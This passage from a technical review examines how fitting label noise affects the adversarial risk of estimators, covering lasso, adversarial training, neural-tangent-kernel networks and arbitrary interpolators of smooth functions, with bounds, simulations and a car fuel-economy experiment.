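The counterexample needs over 40 million features for 20 examples. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with 400 examples, random-sign and log-normal features followed the Gaussian rate closely. Kur and Pathak explain that their proof relies on Gaussian features, and that for other light-tailed features their approach would bound the standard risk only by a constant.

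### Lasso and adversarial training

Lasso regression minimizes (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖₁ instead of fitting the data exactly. In the example with one nonzero coefficient, a penalty of λ = 0.71 gives a standard risk of about 0.16 and an ℓ∞ adversarial risk of about 0.21, each less than half the corresponding risk of the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit. As with ridge regression in the flat-tail model, leaving most of the noise unfitted lowers both risks.

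*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) points out that adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks is closely related to lasso, but that the two differ in how they reach the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator. Adversarial training returns this interpolator exactly when the attack budget is positive but small enough, while lasso only approaches it as the penalty goes to zero.

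Ribeiro and Schön compared ridge regression, lasso, and adversarial training against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on the hidden-factor model. They used 100 training examples, held the ℓ2 length of the inputs constant as they added features, and repeated each setting six times. With a small budget, ℓ2 adversarial training behaved like ridge regression, and the ℓ1 norm of its weights kept growing. With a budget above a threshold, it set all weights to zero. The ℓ1 norm did not keep growing for lasso or ℓ∞ adversarial training, and for lasso with a large enough penalty it fell to zero as the number of features increased. When the penalties, training budgets and test attacks were all set to 0.01, the ℓ∞ adversarial risk of these two methods did not keep growing either.

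This protection eventually comes from predicting zero, which ignores the signal. Lasso returns zero weights once λ reaches (2/n)‖Xᵀy‖∞. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* shows that ℓ∞ adversarial training does the same once the budget reaches ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁. If the length of the inputs is held constant, each feature shrinks as p grows, so both thresholds tend to zero and any fixed penalty or budget eventually exceeds them. Predicting zero is sensible at that point because the attack is many times larger than the features.

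## Beyond linear regression: a linearized network and all interpolators of a smooth function

The predictors so far are all weighted sums of the features, and most come from a minimum-norm rule. Their fragility could depend on either property. Hao and Zhang keep the minimum-norm rule but apply it to a very wide neural network, whose predictions are not linear in the input. Peng and Yang drop both properties and bound the adversarial risk of every method that fits noisy observations of a smooth function.

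### A network that is linear in its weights

Hao and Zhang's network takes p input features and has one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(w, x) = (1/√(mp)) · Σⱼ aⱼ h(vⱼᵀx), with h(z) = max(z, 0).

Each neuron passes on the sum vⱼᵀx if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise (the ReLU function). The vector w contains all m(p + 1) weights, which start at independent standard Gaussian values w₀. In a wide enough network, gradient descent can fit the labels by moving each weight very slightly. The network then stays close to its first-order expansion in the weights,

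f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)ᵀ(w − w₀).

Researchers call this the lazy-training or neural-tangent-kernel regime. Hao and Zhang prove their theorem for the expansion, which is linear in w but nonlinear in x. With a small step size, gradient descent on the expansion converges to the smallest change in the weights that fits all the labels. The trained model is therefore a minimum-norm interpolator whose features are the entries of ∇f(w₀, x). An attacker changes x rather than changing these features directly, so adversarial risk depends on how steeply the prediction changes with x.

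As before, L² is the mean squared input length and T the tail sum, and the largest eigenvalue of Σ stays fixed. The theorem requires m to be much larger than p², and p much larger than both n and L². It also requires L² to be much larger than n^(3/4), and L⁴ much smaller than nT. Since T is at most L², the last condition implies that L² is much smaller than n, so L² must lie between n^(3/4) and n.

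### The ridge hidden in the kernel matrix

The matrix that this interpolator has to invert is K, whose entries are the inner products of the gradients ∇f(w₀, xᵢ) and ∇f(w₀, xⱼ). If φ is the angle between xᵢ and xⱼ, then for a very wide network

Kᵢⱼ ≈ ‖xᵢ‖‖xⱼ‖ · (2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)/(2πp).

Under the theorem's conditions, all training inputs have length about L, and different inputs are nearly at right angles. Expanding around φ = π/2 gives Kᵢⱼ ≈ (xᵢᵀxⱼ + L²/π)/(2p) for different inputs. On the diagonal φ is zero and the entry is L²/p, more than this expansion would give. Adding the difference back yields

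2pK ≈ XXᵀ + (L²/π) · 11ᵀ + (1 − 1/π)L² · I,

where every entry of 11ᵀ is 1. That term acts like an intercept. The last term has the same form as nλI in ridge regression, with λ = 0.68L²/n. At a typical fresh input, the trained network therefore has roughly the slope of a ridge estimator on the raw features, although it still fits every label exactly. Its curved components, which different training inputs barely share, fit what the ridge part leaves over.

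In the flat-tail model, a ridge penalty repaired most of the damage, but the best penalty was about nine times the tail's implicit ridge T/n. Here, if most of the input variance lies in the tail, L² is close to T and the hidden ridge is smaller than T/n. The hidden ridge divides the squared length of the fitted noise by about 1.68², or 2.8, but the squared length still grows with n.

### The two bounds and an example

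With high probability over the training inputs and starting weights, and up to constants, Hao and Zhang obtain

R ≤ B²L/(√p · n^(1/4)) + σ²(n^(−1/8) + k∗/n + n · Σ_{i>k∗} λᵢ²/L⁴),

R_adv ≥ α²σ² · nT/L⁴.

B bounds the distance between w₀ and the weights that generate the true function. The proof of the second line follows the linear one, except that the hidden ridge lowers the contribution of each eigenvalue of order T from about 1/T to about T/(T + 0.68L²)², which is at least of order T/L⁴.

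Their example has n² input features and eⁿ neurons. One eigenvalue of Σ is 1 and the others are all within a constant factor of n^(−6/5), so the spectrum again has one strong direction and a nearly flat tail. Both T and L² are of order n^(4/5), so nT/L⁴ is of order n^(1/5). The n^(−1/8) term dominates the bound on the standard risk because the other terms fall at least as fast as n^(−0.85).

| | n = 10,000 | n = 100 million |
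|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/8), from the standard-risk bound | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| n^(1/5), from the adversarial lower bound | 6.3 | 40 |

Halving the first quantity takes 256 times as much data, which triples the second. The rate is slow because the proof allows for the error in replacing K by its approximation, and the true standard risk may well fall faster. The example also barely meets the theorem's conditions, because L² exceeds n^(3/4) only by a factor of n^(1/20), which is 1.6 at n = 10,000 and reaches 10 only at n = 10²⁰.

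### A target that fades away

The theorem assumes that the true function is itself an expansion around w₀, with weights at most a fixed distance B away. This is a severe restriction because it forces the true function's mean square to tend to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true function differs from the untrained network by at most B‖∇f(w₀, x)‖, whose mean square is B²L²/p. The untrained network's output has mean square L²/(2p). Both mean squares tend to zero because p has to be much larger than L².

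In the example, L²/p is about 0.000016 at n = 10,000, while the noise variance stays fixed. Predicting zero for every input would therefore also have a vanishing standard risk, and its adversarial risk would vanish too. So the theorem does show that fitted noise makes a curved predictor steep, but in a problem with almost nothing to learn. (A remark in the paper replaces the limit on the distance with one on the second moments of the weight differences, which allows a larger total distance.) Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) make a related objection in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, that Hao and Zhang's assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

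### From slope to worst-case error

The proof bounds the average squared slope of the trained network and then sets

R_adv = α² · E‖∇ₓf̂(x)‖²,

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. Hao and Zhang give no argument for this equation. For a linear predictor the right-hand side is a valid lower bound, because the slope is the same everywhere. A curved function can be steep without ever changing much: 0.01 · sin(1000x) has slopes of up to 10 but never moves by more than 0.02.

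The step is plausible for this network, though. The starting weights determine which neurons are active at a given input, and an attack of size α turns the input by an angle of at most about α/L. A fraction of about α/(πL) of the randomly oriented neurons then switches on or off. In the example with n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, this is less than 0.1 percent, so the slope should hardly change along the way. A proof would still have to bound the combined effect of the neurons that switch. (The next line of the proof uses an inequality that is false as printed, but a factor of ½ repairs it.)

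Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, prove such a step for a related network. Its hidden neurons have fixed random directions of length 1, and training changes only the output weights. If those weights stay within certain bounds, the largest error that an attack can cause is

|e| + α · ‖∇ₓf̂(x)‖,

plus a remainder that vanishes as the number of input features d grows. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU neuron is linear on either side of zero and that few neurons are close enough to zero to switch. The result doesn't fill the gap in Hao and Zhang's proof, because their network trains both layers, is much wider relative to its input, and becomes steeper without limit.

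Hassani and Javanmard use the step to derive an exact formula for the adversarial risk when the number of neurons N, the sample size n and d grow in proportion. It has the same form as the formula for linear models with Gaussian inputs, with the typical slope of the network replacing ‖θ̂‖₂. An advantage over linear regression is that N can change while the inputs stay the same.

With three examples per input feature and a linear true function, the widest networks have the lowest risk when there is no attack. Without label noise and with budgets up to 0.5, the adversarial risk is lowest at a finite N above n and then rises. For budgets of 1 or more, the adversarial risk at every width exceeds the risk of predicting zero. These results are for an adversarially trained network. As Peng and Yang point out, such an estimator doesn't interpolate, and since extra width can hurt it without any label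 noise, fitted noise cannot fully explain why width hurts.

### Every interpolator of a smooth function

Peng and Yang study labels yᵢ = f∗(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where f∗ is a smooth function on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and the noise is Gaussian. The dimension d stays fixed as n grows, and the inputs have a density on the cube that lies between two positive constants. The number β measures the smoothness of f∗. Functions with bounded slope have β = 1, and larger values require more bounded derivatives. The adversarial risk is defined as before, except that it is also averaged over training sets, and α is now the radius of the attack.

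A predictor δ-interpolates the data if it comes within δ of every training label, so δ = 0 means an exact fit. Beyond this, Peng and Yang place no restriction on the method. Up to constants, the lowest worst-case adversarial risk that any δ-interpolator can achieve over functions of smoothness β is

α^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + E[max (|εᵢ| − δ)₊²],

where the maximum is over the training points within distance α of a random fresh input, and (z)₊ is z if positive and 0 otherwise. The first term reflects how much the true function can change within the attack radius, much like the baseline α²‖θ‖∗² of the linear model. The second is the usual cost of estimating the function from n examples. Without the requirement to interpolate, these two terms alone give the best achievable rate.

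The lower bound for the third term has a short proof. Suppose f∗ is zero everywhere. Then an interpolator's value at each training point xᵢ is within δ of the noise εᵢ. An attacker can move the fresh input to the training point within reach that has the largest |εᵢ|, where the error is at least |εᵢ| − δ.

To show that interpolation need not increase adversarial risk by more than this, Peng and Yang take a good smooth estimator and replace its values at the training points with the observed labels. The standard risk doesn't change, because a new input almost never coincides with a training point. They also show that continuous and even differentiable interpolators can achieve the same rate if they return to the smooth estimator quickly enough around each training point.

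The table gives the third term for exact interpolation in two dimensions, with uniform inputs, ℓ2 attacks and σ² = 1, ignoring the edges of the square. An attack can reach about πnα² training points. If the true function is zero, the third term is the entire adversarial risk of the interpolator that predicts zero everywhere except at the training points.

| Attack radius α | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
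|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 18.4 |

When the attack rarely reaches a training point, it raises the risk by roughly the probability of reaching one times the noise variance, which is of order nαᵈ. Once α is of order n^(−1/d), the typical spacing of the training points, there is usually a point within reach and the risk no longer converges to zero. At somewhat larger radii the attacker can choose among many points, and the risk grows like log(nαᵈ). Predicting zero then does better, because its risk stays bounded.

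Each row of the table also shows what Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size, in which more data makes every interpolator worse at a fixed radius. In linear models the attack term also grew with n, but in proportion to n rather than log n.

Interpolation makes an estimator vulnerable to much smaller attacks. For β = 1 and d = 2, the rate without an attack is n^(−1/2). An estimator that need not interpolate can keep this rate up to an attack radius of order n^(−1/4), but an interpolator can keep it only up to order n^(−3/4). At n = 10,000, these radii are 0.1 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

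### How close a fit is too close

Predictors that fit the labels only to within a tolerance δ can also have high adversarial risk. If δ stays below a fixed multiple of σ, the rates are the same as for an exact fit. If δ grows, but more slowly than √(log n), the adversarial risk at radii above n^(−1/d) still cannot fall as fast as any power of n. The third term stops mattering when δ is a large enough multiple of √(log n). The largest of n Gaussian noise values is about σ√(2 log n), or 4.3σ for n = 10,000, so a predictor allowed errors of this size has to fit almost none of the noise.

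Peng and Yang apply this to deep networks. If the mean squared training error is at most a constant times σ²/n, no single error exceeds a fixed multiple of σ, and the lower bounds hold for any architecture. They conclude that networks trained this far cannot be optimally robust. But the bounds are weak in high dimension, which Peng and Yang call a blessing of dimensionality. With a million examples, the critical radius n^(−1/d) is 0.001 for d = 2 and about 0.5, half the side of the cube, for d = 20.

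### Simulations and car data

In their simulations, Peng and Yang drew inputs uniformly from [−2, 2] and added noise of variance 0.5. The table shows the median risks over 100 repetitions for f∗(x) = x³ − x and n = 80. The second and third methods adjust the first method's predictions at the training points to within the stated distance of the labels.

| Method | Fit to the training labels | α = 0 | α = 0.05 |
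|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | No requirement | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted | Within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, adjusted | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with singular weights | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm ReLU network | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

At α = 0.05, the true function has an adversarial risk of about 0.06, and the attack can reach two training points on average. The third term of the rate is then about 0.07 for the looser adjustment and 0.39 for the tighter one. These values are reasonably close to the observed increases of 0.045 and 0.33.

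The fourth method is the closest to benign overfitting. It fits the data exactly by giving a training point unlimited weight as the input approaches it. Its standard risk is nearly the same as that of ordinary local polynomial regression, but its risk under attack is five times as high. The last method uses the ReLU network with the smallest weights among those that fit the data, and its results vary widely, with a standard error of 2.2 under attack.

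Also as predicted, raising n from 80 to 300 reduced the risk of local polynomial regression from 0.191 to 0.121 but increased that of the singular-weight version from 1.233 to 2.246, for f∗(x) = x + cos(3x) and α = 0.1.

The real-data experiment uses a network with three hidden layers, trained on 300 of 392 cars, to predict fuel economy. With two features, weight and horsepower, the error without an attack rose by 14 percent between passes 30 and 1,000 through the training data, from 0.595 to 0.681. When an attacker could change each feature by a tenth of its range, the error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The error was lowest after 30 passes without an attack and after 20 with one, so the best time to stop training was earlier under attack.

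With all the predictors, the adversarial error rose less sharply. Peng and Yang attribute this to the higher dimension, but the additional predictors also carry more information about fuel economy, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Spikes and tails

Fitted noise increases adversarial risk in both the linear models and Peng and Yang's setting, but the interpolators fit it in different ways. The linear interpolator spreads the noise over the covariance tail, which makes the prediction equally steep everywhere. A good interpolator in low dimension confines each noise value to a narrow spike around its training point, so an attacker can exploit the spike only from nearby inputs.

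In the flat-tail example with n = 100 and p = 10,000, the nearly orthogonal tail parts keep any two inputs at least about 1.4 apart. An attack of size 0.1 cannot reach any training point, so the argument about the largest noise value within reach gives no extra risk. But the attack still adds about 1 to the squared error. High dimension therefore protects against spikes, but not against noise in a covariance tail.

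Minimum-norm networks can have spikes too. Hou and colleagues study very wide networks in fixed dimension, again in the lazy-training regime, but assume only that the true function is bounded. If nαᵈ tends to infinity, the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is at least of order log(nαᵈ). They prove the same bound for a modified kernel that adds a small spike around each training point. The spike's width is n^(−3/d), much smaller than the typical spacing between points, n^(−1/d). With this kernel, the standard risk tends to zero for smooth functions, so overfitting is again benign only when there is no attack.

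Stopping training early avoids the problem, as a ridge penalty did in the flat-tail model. Hou and colleagues show that if the true function has Sobolev smoothness s > d/2 (roughly, s square-integrable derivatives), training for a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) gives the best possible adversarial rate.

In their experiments, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose as training continued. In one dimension it rose drastically, while with five or ten features it levelled off above its minimum. They also tried to repair the finished interpolator by combining its predictions at many randomly shifted copies of each input and discarding the extremes. This kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly with more features.
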